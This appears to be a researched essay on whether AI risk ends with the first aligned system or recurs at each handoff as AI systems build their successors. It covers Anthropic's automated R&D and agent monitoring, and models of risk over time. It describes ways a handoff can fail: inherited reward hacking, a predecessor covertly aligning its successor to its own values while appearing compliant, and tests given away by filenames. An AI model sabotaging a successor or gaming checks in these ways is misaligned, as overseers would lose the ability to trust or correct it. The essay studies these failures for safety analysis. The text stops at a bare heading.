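# Successive AI generations and the risk that remains after the first aligned system

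## The question and the terms it uses

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) release a more capable system every few months and now use their existing systems to help build new ones. AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from such systems, has long been concerned with the moment when AI first becomes powerful enough to escape human control. Many arguments in the field are based on a single transition, in which humanity either gets the first very powerful system right or does not, and if it does, the worst of the danger is over. The opposing argument is that the transition repeats. A more powerful system eventually replaces each powerful one, someone has to make the new system safe as well, and success with the first system may not carry over to later ones.

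Suppose a company builds a system, A, that can do AI research as well as the company's staff. A is safe, in that it does what the company intends even when nobody is watching. The company sets A to work on a more capable system, B. A writes most of the code, prepares the training data and runs many of the tests the company uses to decide whether to trust B. B passes, takes over A's job and trains C, which is more capable still. By this point no human researcher follows all of the work. The question is whether the danger ended once the company had built A.

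The description does not settle the matter. A may have worked conscientiously and still overlooked a flaw in B, which B then built into C. Or A may have done the job better than any human team could have, and B better still, making each step safer than the last. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described the same sequence as a real prospect. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* quotes the company's statement that "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it".

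### The terms

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, including when it is unobserved or in new situations. The last condition is the hardest to meet, since a system could behave well in every test and still fail it. Alignment is a property of a single system, so one system's alignment does not imply another's without further argument. Alignment is also distinct from competence, and an aligned system can be wrong about many things, including its successor.

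Transformative AI is AI that can change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, including by doing AI research itself. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems design and train their successors, which then do the same.

A generation is an AI system, or family of systems, that a more capable one replaces. Its successor is the more capable system that it helps to build, train or check. The handoff is the step at which responsibility for safety passes from a generation to its successor. The example above has two handoffs, from A to B and from B to C.

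Real generations are harder to count. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes as two variants of one underlying model, promoted for their cost and speed. Together they make one generation at most, and arguably less than one. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do, also learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended in July, in August–September and in September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A generous count that included these models would give a new generation every month or two, and a strict count would give far fewer. Any claim about the risk of a hundred handoffs depends on which count its author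 means.

Catastrophe here means human extinction, or something comparably bad and irreversible, such as a permanent loss of human control over the future. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files may well be misaligned, but it has not caused a catastrophe. The acute risk period is the time when the risk of catastrophe from new AI is unusually high. A risk budget is a cap on the total probability of catastrophe that a society will accept over a stated period. The philosopher Toby Ord has applied this idea to threats to human survival in general.

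### One transition or a chain

On the one-transition view, aligning the first transformative system ends the acute risk period, because an aligned and very capable A would either handle B better than people could or keep anyone from building a dangerous B. On the chain view, the acute risk period lasts as long as more capable systems keep replacing one another. Each handoff could fail, and even if each chance of failure is small, the overall chance grows with the number of handoffs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given figures for this effect.

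Both sides hold that a misaligned A could be catastrophic, and both can accept that many generations will follow A. The one-transition view requires only that the later handoffs be close to free of risk. Someone who takes the chain view can still be optimistic, since the chain could be short or each handoff very safe. The two sides disagree about whether one safe generation can be relied on to make the next one safe, and whether the risk at each handoff falls quickly enough for the total to stay small.

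The answer affects what developers should do now. If the one-transition view is correct, it makes sense to put nearly all available effort into A and accept some delay to get it right. If the chain view is correct, even an excellent A is only a beginning, and a method that works once is much less useful than one that keeps working on systems more capable than those it was designed for.

### How much of the work AI systems do in 2026

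Part of the example already describes ordinary practice at Anthropic. In September 2026 the company published an index of how much of its own AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy without a human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task by itself after a general instruction, with a person overseeing the work. In August, Anthropic put more than 90% of its AI R&D at "collaborates" or above and 26% at "leads", up from less than 1% in February. It did not find Claude fully autonomous in any area it measured.

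Anthropic produced these figures about itself, with Claude's help. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Vlădescu (2026) in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași*, one Claude agent searched internal messages and documents and identified about 15,000 R&D activities, another system investigated how each activity had been done, and another rated the AI's contribution on the six-level scale. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of any standard method. The rise from under 1% to 26% is large enough that some error in the ratings would not erase it, but the exact level deserves less confidence.

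In an amended filing for its public share offering, Anthropic wrote that "each version of Claude is used to help build the next". Citing the same filing, Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September, and that it increasingly runs experiments, generates and processes training data, and automates evaluations and safety audits. For the question of handoffs, the kind of work matters more than the percentage. Claude helps shape its successor through its work on training data, and its work on safety audits helps people decide whether to trust that successor.

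In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose. In one of their examples, from alignment research, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that each team could close. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The poor transfer is a problem for anyone who hopes that A will solve B's alignment, since B is by definition the larger or more capable system.

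Humans do supervise the agents, but they review very little of the work. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. The low rate of blocked actions doesn't by itself show whether the agents seldom misbehave or the monitor misses some of their misbehavior.

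Estimates of how much all this speeds up the arrival of new generations have changed quickly. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

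The newest figures come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small outside team spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. The Indian Express reports that the team estimated scores on a composite of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Combining the two central estimates suggests that AI alone made progress around 1.7 times as fast, though METR did not calculate this figure itself. METR has therefore not shown that AI by itself has doubled the pace, but its margin of error easily allows for that.

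Even this estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that the redacted details would show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training unaided.

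Some outside researchers doubt that these developments are very significant. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that the growing share of AI-written code shows a helpful technology and not "a great leap". He was responding to the June essay, months before METR's assessment, and lines of code are a poor measure of research progress. His objection is weaker against a measured change in how fast the models themselves improve, but it still has some force because faster progress under human direction differs from an AI building its successor alone. In May, Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that an AI able to make a better version of itself autonomously was more likely than not by the end of 2028, and Vlădescu reports that he has since brought the likely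 date forward to 2027. This forecast comes from an executive of a company with an interest in the matter, and it may well be wrong. But the question of A, B and C arises as soon as people rely on one generation's work to judge the next, which they already do to some extent, even without full autonomy.

### The two outcomes that Anthropic holds open

In the same essay, Favaro and Clark consider three ways this might develop. Capabilities may stall, in which case no long chain of generations follows. Development may become largely automated while people still set research directions and judge results, which is where Anthropic thinks the evidence points for now. Or AI systems may become able to build their successors by themselves, leaving people to oversee and verify the work. Anthropic writes that one of the things it is least certain about is how the alignment problem would go in this last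 case, and it describes two very different outcomes.

In one of them, the models are aligned enough, and good enough at research, to discover and apply alignment solutions that people have not found. If they can't, they might be wise enough to halt development. In the other, the rare cases of misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

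For the good outcome, A must be aligned and must also have the judgement either to solve a problem that its makers could not solve, or to recognise that it cannot solve it and stop. The same essay finds Claude weakest in this kind of judgement. An A that was perfectly well-intentioned but mediocre at alignment research would meet the definition of alignment and could still hand over to a dangerous B.

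Occasional faults in early systems are enough to produce the bad outcome if they grow from one generation to the next, even if no early system is badly misaligned. Whether they would grow is disputed, and the essay gives no mechanism by which they must. More capable models might equally find and remove their predecessors' faults. Anthropic assigns no probability to either outcome and adds that people may be unable to build the tools they would need to tell which one they were heading for.

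The company raised the worry again in its share-offering documents in October. It told investors that with recursive self-improvement, models could replicate flaws in future models in ways "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The passage is weak evidence about how likely the outcome is, because companies planning to go public routinely list every risk they can think of. A statement in the amended filing is more telling because it concerns what the company itself is prepared to do. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which cites TechCrunch, Anthropic does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design later generations fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding of the process. The company also conceded in that filing that it had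 not always recognised past accelerations promptly and might fail to recognise the next one in time.

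## The view that one aligned system ends the acute period

Anthropic does not yet expect to be able to safely leave the design of later Claude models to Claude. Much earlier writing on advanced AI, however, rests on the hope that a capable, well-behaved machine could one day take over this kind of work from people.

The idea goes back at least to *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research lecture by the statistician I. J. Good (1959). Good predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled it, and Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

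Good returned to the subject in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that the first one would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

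The condition is sometimes left out. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ends the quotation just before it. Without the condition, Good seems to promise that the first machine settles everything. Even with it, he promises less than people often assume, because the first machine tells us only how to control that machine. His argument assumes that it will go on to design better ones, even though humans may have stopped inventing, and he gives no assurance in this sentence about controlling those. In the 1959 lecture, the outcome depends on "the machines", in the plural, which is closer to the chain view.

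Good also wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He therefore saw the machine as both a protection and a danger, and later versions of the one-transition view rely heavily on the idea that it would protect people.

### Step risk and state risk

Much of the view's modern vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Bostrom considered the possibility that the first project to build one would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for the project to dominate the world. If that system were aligned, it could stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Much more would then depend on the first system than on later ones.

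The book also distinguishes between state risks and step risks. *State vs. step risk*, on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), explains that a state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, if nobody can deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The clearest example is the arrival of advanced AI.

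The difference affects how fast one should go. A state risk always gives some reason to leave the dangerous state sooner, but a step risk gives no general reason to hurry or delay. Waiting to take the step helps only if it makes the step safer.

However, AI as a whole counts as a step risk only if there is one step, or at most a few. If a more capable generation arrives every year and each handoff carries some risk, the total risk grows with time, much as the asteroid risk does, even though each handoff is a step risk. The same EA Forum entry infers that most existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a comparably permanent loss) comes from transitions, since human-made risks are larger than natural ones and tend to be step risks. This supports the one-transition view only if the number of transitions is small.

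### MIRI's acute risk period

MIRI (2017) used the phrase "acute risk period" in a fundraising post about how AI could go well. The post reasoned backwards from a good long-run future, asking at each stage what would most likely have come before. Humanity would first need a stable period in which to work out what it wants without being rushed. That requires ending the acute risk period, since people who make irreversible decisions under severe time pressure will probably make them badly. To end it, someone needs a risk-mitigating technology.

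MIRI thought the most likely way to obtain that technology in time was to use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. The AGI would carry out a small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks, just enough to end the acute period. MIRI called such a system a "minimal aligned AGI".

"Minimal" describes the system's capabilities. MIRI wanted developers to make alignment their top priority and also to give the system no more ability than the job required. It expected alignment to be very difficult, and each added capability to make it substantially harder. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains this position because some readers thought MIRI was recommending a minimum of alignment work followed by immediate deployment.

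Unlike A in the story of A, B and C, MIRI's first system does not have to align its successor. MIRI places "solving the full alignment problem for fully autonomous AGI systems" in the stable period, after the acute one has ended, so it did expect a second and harder alignment problem. The first system's technology would remove the time pressure, and people could take as long as they needed to solve that problem before attempting the later handoff. This seems a considerably stronger position than one in which A trains B without assurance that B will be aligned.

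This view also depends on demanding conditions. The project that builds the system needs a long enough lead to spend substantial time on safety, a trustworthy command, and a detailed account of what all of the system's AGI-level computation is doing. In 2017, MIRI did not believe that any existing project met its full set of conditions. It offered the sequence as the most plausible explanation of success if success occurred, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast. AI companies in 2026 are not building a single minimal system and then stopping.

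Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the people most closely associated with MIRI, still want a stable period but no longer plan to use an early AGI to reach it. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they now propose a treaty of unlimited duration that bans advanced AI. Bostrom adds that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

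### The argument in premises

Good, Bostrom and MIRI would each word the argument differently, but a reconstruction that captures what they share looks like this:

- Premise 1: The danger from advanced AI lies mainly in the transition to the first transformative system.
- Premise 2: An aligned transformative system can manage the other large risks, including the risk from later AI.
- Premise 3: It will in fact do so, and alignment will survive the system's own replacement.
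- Conclusion: Once the first transformative system is aligned, risk falls to a low level and stays there.

Those who take the chain view can accept much of the first premise and dispute only that the danger is concentrated in the first transition. The second premise is about what an aligned system could do. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence could advise on global decisions, help governments avoid war and counter new biological weapons. Such a system could plausibly also detect flaws in other AI systems that human researchers would miss, although this is a prediction about something nobody has built.

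The chain argument attacks the third premise, which contains three claims that are easy to conflate. First, people must let A manage the risks, which competing companies and governments may refuse to do. Second, A must stay aligned for as long as it has the job. Third, when B replaces A, B must be aligned too. An aligned A gives some reason to expect that B will be aligned, but even a conscientious A can overlook a flaw in B.

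A looser use of the word "aligned" can hide this gap. In *Charting the precipice*, David Bernard (2023) of the research organisation Rethink Priorities summarises a common form of the view, in which aligned AI is "by definition" not itself a threat to humanity, and most likely deals with every other existential threat as well. This definition covers A but not B. Stretching it so that a system counts as aligned only if all its successors are safe would make the third premise true automatically. But then studying A would not be enough to establish that A was aligned, and the first alignment problem would be far harder than the argument implies.

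A defender could also reply that A need never be replaced. MIRI's minimal system comes close to this, since people would use it for a few tasks and then pause. But somebody must then prevent every other developer from building B for as long as B remains unsafe to build.

### The time of perils

The one-transition view is a version of the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now and will be very low later if humanity survives. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase for the period a civilisation passes through once it has invented technologies powerful enough to destroy it. He wrote that some civilisations set limits on what they do and get through, while others perish. On the one-transition view, aligned AI moves humanity from high risk to very low risk.

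The philosopher David Thorstad has examined how much depends on this hypothesis. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value v, and every century carries the same probability r of extinction. The expected value of the future, meaning its value weighted by the chance that it happens, is then

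V = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

In the model, reducing this century's risk by a fraction f while leaving all later risk unchanged is worth f × v, however high the risk r is. Surviving this century secures the century itself and everything expected after it, which together are worth v/r. The reduction raises the chance of survival by f × r, so r cancels out when the two are multiplied. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the people saved will probably not last long. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, which is half the value of a century.

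Thorstad then tries several ways to rescue the idea that reducing a high risk has enormous value. Letting the value of each century grow is not enough. Even if value grows with the square of time, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth less than five present centuries. An action that makes every future century safer is more relevant to AI. If it removes 90% of the risk in all centuries, so that 20% becomes 2%, the gain is 45 centuries, which is large but far below the astronomical figures that some advocates have in mind. An aligned AI that made the world ten times safer forever would still leave a fairly short expected future.

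What does work is a steep fall. In Thorstad's time-of-perils model, the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level, rₗ. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V(safe),

where V(safe) is the value of a future at the low level of risk, v(1 − rₗ)/rₗ. The first term can never exceed v, so any very large value must come from the second. That requires the perilous period to be short and the later risk to be very low. The following table applies the formula to a one-tenth reduction of a 20% risk, with the results in units of one century's value.

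| Length of the perilous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% per century | Later risk 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the perilous period lasts 50 centuries, it hardly matters how safe the world becomes afterwards, because humanity is very unlikely to survive that long. Thorstad argues that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, and that people who believe risk is high therefore have less reason than they suppose to think reducing it is overwhelmingly important. His argument does not show that reducing risk is worthless, because someone who cares mainly about people alive today still has a strong reason to avoid a 20% chance of extinction, whatever happens in later centuries.

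Defenders reply that aligned AI causes the fall in risk. One defender whom Bernard quotes expects the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because aligned AI blocks threats from misaligned AI. The same defender adds that reaching such a robust state need not be certain. If the chance is better than even, the life expectancy of civilisation is almost as long, on a logarithmic scale, as if success were guaranteed. The arithmetic is right, because halving a very large number changes its logarithm only slightly.

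But this reply assumes that the later risk is low, which is the point at issue in the chain argument. In the last column of the table, the later risk is 0.01% per century. If a new AI generation arrives every year and nothing else can cause a catastrophe, the risk from each handoff can be at most about one in a million. An aligned first system might keep the risk that low, but claiming that it will is much stronger than claiming that the first system is safe, and requires an argument about the later handoffs as well.

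Bernard shows how much else the full case needs. He divides it into four broad claims: existential risk is high and people can reduce it; aligned transformative AI will bring it down to a persistently very low level; the result will be a long, large and good future; and morality gives overwhelming weight to bringing that future about. He then breaks these into 18 smaller premises. Five of the premises about present risk come from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith:

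- it will become possible and affordable to build AI that plans and understands its strategic position;
- there will be strong incentives to deploy it;
- aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones;
- some misaligned systems will be deployed and will seek power;
- some of these will permanently disempower all of humanity.

A sixth premise is that other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, are serious but do not destroy humanity before aligned AI arrives. For risk to fall, Bernard says, the remaining risks must be solvable, and AI must be powerful enough to solve them and "keep them solved indefinitely". That last condition involves successor systems, since no one expects the first transformative system to run unchanged for thousands of years. He also lists futures in which the case fails. In one, humanity gets through the first time of perils with the help of aligned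 AI but does not get through a later one.

Bernard considers it reasonable to give the whole case a low probability because so many of its premises are uncertain. But he describes the premises as placeholders, not steps in a strict proof, and they are not independent, because an AI able to solve one of these risks would probably be able to solve others. Multiplying 18 probabilities as though they were unrelated would therefore exaggerate the doubt. The one-transition view also depends on much less than the full case. It doesn't depend on any claim about the value of the distant future or the right moral theory, so a low probability for all 18 premises together does not count directly against it.

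### What marks the end

Supporters of the one-transition view have different events in mind when they speak of the end of the danger, and there are at least three candidates.

The earliest marker is the first aligned AGI, the A of the example. It gives the view its practical appeal, because a single project could reach it and it may be fairly close. The third premise is also most doubtful for this marker, since every later handoff is still to come.

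A second candidate is the point at which someone has found a method that solves alignment for superintelligence. If the method works on systems far more capable than those its inventors tested it on, it already covers B, C and many of their successors, so much of the risk described by the chain view has been dealt with by the time this point is reached.

The third and latest marker is a stable, aligned superintelligence together with reasonably good governance of the world. Risk stays low after this point almost by definition, because a superintelligence that might hand over to a misaligned successor next year is not stable, and a world in which a rival could build a dangerous system unhindered is not well governed. The marker therefore assumes that a large part of the chain has already gone well. This makes it very plausible that the danger ends there, but it does not show that the time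 between A and that point is safe, and that time may contain many handoffs.

In MIRI's version of this view, the acute risk ends once someone has used technology that the first aligned AGI helped to develop, but before anyone has solved the full alignment problem. That stability makes it possible to solve the harder problem slowly. Others might hope to solve alignment for superintelligence first and use the resulting systems to improve governance. The order matters because a world without effective governance may not have enough time to solve the harder problem.

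An argument can easily go wrong by using the first marker to estimate how soon the danger could be over and the third to explain why it would not return, because no single event then has both properties. Anyone who claims that aligning "the first system" ends the acute risk period should therefore specify which system they mean and what else must be true of the world at that moment.

### Risk after launch in Bostrom's timing model

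Bostrom's 2026 paper gives a precise example of the first marker at work. He asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence if one considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. In his simplest model, people can expect another 40 years of life without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine reduces everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

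(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the probability of failure. The condition holds for any x below about 97%.

This calculation includes the risk from AI only once, at launch. After a successful launch, only a small, constant chance of death remains, which Bostrom bases on present-day mortality among the young, mostly from external causes such as accidents. The model therefore combines a single step risk with a low state risk, and has no term for a second generation of AI. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that superintelligence may arrive through continuous, incremental advances and deployments, with no specific moment of launch, but he thinks the structural considerations should carry over.

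Whether later risks change Bostrom's conclusion depends on their size, which can be tested by adding a constant yearly chance of an AI catastrophe after launch. This extends Bostrom's model and is not his own result. If the added risk is 0.1% a year, life expectancy after a successful launch drops from 1,400 years to about 580, and the acceptable failure rate at launch falls only from 97% to 93%. At 1% a year, life expectancy is about 93 years and the acceptable failure rate is 57%. Above roughly 2.4% a year, a launch shortens life expectancy even if the first system is certain to be safe. Bostrom's conclusion holds quite well under small recurring risks because he compares them with ordinary ageing and death, which are very dangerous for existing people. It would not hold if there were a handoff to a new system every year and each one carried a risk of several per cent.

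In Bostrom's more detailed models, developers reach AGI, then pause to make the system safer before deploying it. He expects safety work to go unusually fast at this stage because researchers can study the real system and use its abilities to help them. The fastest progress lasts perhaps weeks to months, and a slower but still rapid phase lasts about a year. This supports a short pause if A is the only system that matters. But if B is ready before the year is over, some of what researchers learned about A may not apply to B, and they would have to study B too, though with A's help.

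## How each AI could align the next, and how a handoff can fail

If B is ready before people have finished studying A, they will have to make B safe with A's help. Many researchers see using each AI to help align the next as the most promising way to align systems far more capable than humans. People would align a system about as capable as themselves, that system would align a slightly more capable one, and so on.

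*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* calls this "alignment bootstrapping" and lists plans that depend on it, including those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described an early version of the idea in 2022. He proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, meaning an AI system just aligned and capable enough to speed up the research needed to align its successors. He thought a complete solution might be beyond human researchers, but that they could still recognise a good proposal from an AI, since judging an idea is often easier than coming up with it.

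Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives another reason to prefer this route. Anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence unaided could also build Leike's modest system, which might be possible even if the direct route is not. Carlsmith adds that using such a system does not require "hand-off", his term for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe. A can take on much of the responsibility for B while people still check A's work.

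### The argument as an induction

The AI researcher Leo Gao has framed the hopeful argument as a mathematical induction. A proof by induction shows that a statement is true of the first item in a series (the base case), and that if it is true of one item, it is true of the next (the induction step). The statement must then be true of every item. In Gao's version, the base case is that the first AI in the chain is aligned, and the induction step is that each AI can create and align its successor.

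Gao thinks the base case is not very hard to satisfy if the first AI resembles current models. These models sometimes lie or flatter, but they mostly try to do what people ask, and he finds it very unlikely that they are secretly biding their time. However, he was exploring a scenario in which such models are already close to starting the chain without any breakthroughs, and he did not think that scenario very likely. He also treated the induction step as a condition and did not try to prove it.

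*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) is the fullest defence of the step. It is a reply by the safety researcher Joshua Clymer, under the username joshc, to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clymer argues that each generation has to align only a slightly more capable successor, so the task does not obviously become much harder as capabilities grow.

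joshc describes two ways this could go. The first starts with AI systems that are as trustworthy as the most trustworthy people alive and would remain safe even if given unlimited power. The second starts only with agents that developers have trained to reliably follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. The developers ask these agents to build a system that can be trusted with 24-month tasks. That system builds one for harder tasks or other fields, and so on. He calls this a "basin of instruction following", in which partial alignment leads to stronger alignment.

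joshc suggests that many 12-month agents could together supervise a 24-month agent by scoring its work. The weaker agents could also collect hard forecasting questions from historical data and train the successor on them while withholding the answers. The weaker agents could not have answered the questions themselves, but they know what happened and the successor does not. This works well for forecasting because the outcomes are known, but it is less clear what the withheld answer would be when the question is whether the successor is trustworthy.

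According to Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the whole process works only if the developer's most powerful system stays within the "safety range", the level of capability that people know how to make safe, all the way to superintelligence. An aligned A helps only if its work extends the safety range at least as fast as the rest of the developer's work extends capability.

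### What each generation has to pass on

Vaniver, a commenter on joshc's post, objected that the first story assumes from the start that alignment is solved, and that the second does much the same less obviously. The objection is strong against the first story but weaker against the second because, as joshc himself points out, trusting an agent to do research similar to the research it was trained on is easier than trusting it with the world. An early agent might be able to seize power by sabotaging its successor, but it would have to break instructions on a familiar kind of task to do so. joshc also notes that models trained to follow instructions in one narrow area, such as answering questions in English, tend to follow them in programming and in other languages too.

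That makes the base case easier to believe, but much more then depends on the induction step. If A hands over to B, and B will later hand over to C, B must be both aligned and good at aligning C. People or other systems must also be able to judge B's research well enough to know whether it has succeeded. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its account of what a developer must establish before deploying an agent to do alignment research. Each handoff must therefore produce a system that is aligned and can pass on both its alignment and this same ability.

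The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that the two parts can be separated once people have left the process. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he calls fully automated alignment research close to a contradiction in terms, because creating the automated researcher is "the last bit of alignment work we do". After that, the combined system that people set in motion is either aligned or not, so A and the procedures around it must already contain, at least as a disposition, everything B, C and D need to be safe. This brings back the one-transition view, but only by making the first alignment problem cover the whole chain. The argument applies much less if people keep checking and can still intervene.

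### Four ways a handoff can fail

An aligned A can misjudge what people wanted. Suppose the company asks A to make B honest. A sincerely tries, but it takes the request to mean that B should never state a falsehood. It succeeds at that, and B becomes very good at misleading people with true statements. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how this problem could grow when a system revises the process that selects its successors. The revised process may apply different preferences or accept successors that the old one would have rejected, so guarantees established for the old process have to be checked again.

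People may also give A too little guidance, so that it has to decide much that its makers had not settled. Conitzer took part in a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to begin recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing computer vulnerabilities to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they varied so widely because the participants were imagining quite different outcomes.

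A can also understand the goal perfectly but make a mistake in checking B. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry most about this failure. Nobody can safely give B the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what happens, so A must rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they reveal about B. People are often poor judges of such work, which calls into question Leike's hope that they could recognise a good proposal. Even a small slip can ruin a test. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, a research agent saves a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden objective) in a file called "scheming_test.py". If B sees the filename, it may pass only because the name reveals the test's purpose.

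The overall verdict can be wrong even if every individual result is right. Suppose A produces ten papers, each reporting a result that is three times as likely if B is not scheming as if it is, and a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that B is scheming. If the papers are independent, that chance falls to about 1 in 59,000. But the papers might all rely on one theory of how models behave. If there is still a 10% chance that the theory is false, and the papers provide no evidence either way in that case, the chance that B is scheming is about 5%. These invented figures illustrate Bowkis and colleagues' concern that research can look overwhelming while sharing a hidden assumption.

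A can also pass on a flaw that it has not detected in itself. For example, A may have learned in training that graders reward confident answers. If A then favours confidence when it grades the answers used to train B, B becomes more overconfident than A was. A is unlikely to catch this, because it judges B's answers to be correct. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports a similar worry from Jack Clark, who points out that cheating is the most efficient solution in many training environments, so a model trained there learns that cheating is good. If A designs B's training environments, it could easily build in the same lesson. Bowkis and colleagues expect the damage to spread further once AI systems also invent the measures of alignment, because all later research that optimises for a flawed measure would inherit the flaw.

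The remaining way a handoff can fail is through deliberate sabotage. A misaligned A would not need to be capable of taking over the world, because it could secretly align B to its own values and leave the takeover to B. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a multiple-choice question in which an AI designing its successor must choose between two sets of techniques. One would truly align the successor with the official specification, even if the AI's own preferences are lost. The other would align the successor with the AI's own values while making it appear to evaluators to follow the specification. A model that picks the first option has not shown what it would do with a real successor.

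Deliberate shaping requires a predecessor that is already misaligned, so it normally follows an earlier failure that nobody caught. The other three failures can happen even when A has the best intentions, so showing convincingly that A is not scheming rules out only deliberate shaping.

A may also truthfully report that it found no way to align B. Bowkis and colleagues count this as a failure of the research programme, but it leads to a dangerous handoff only if the company deploys B anyway, as companies in a race may do. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* questions whether companies will carry out alignment bootstrapping at all.

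### Drift, sudden breaks and repair

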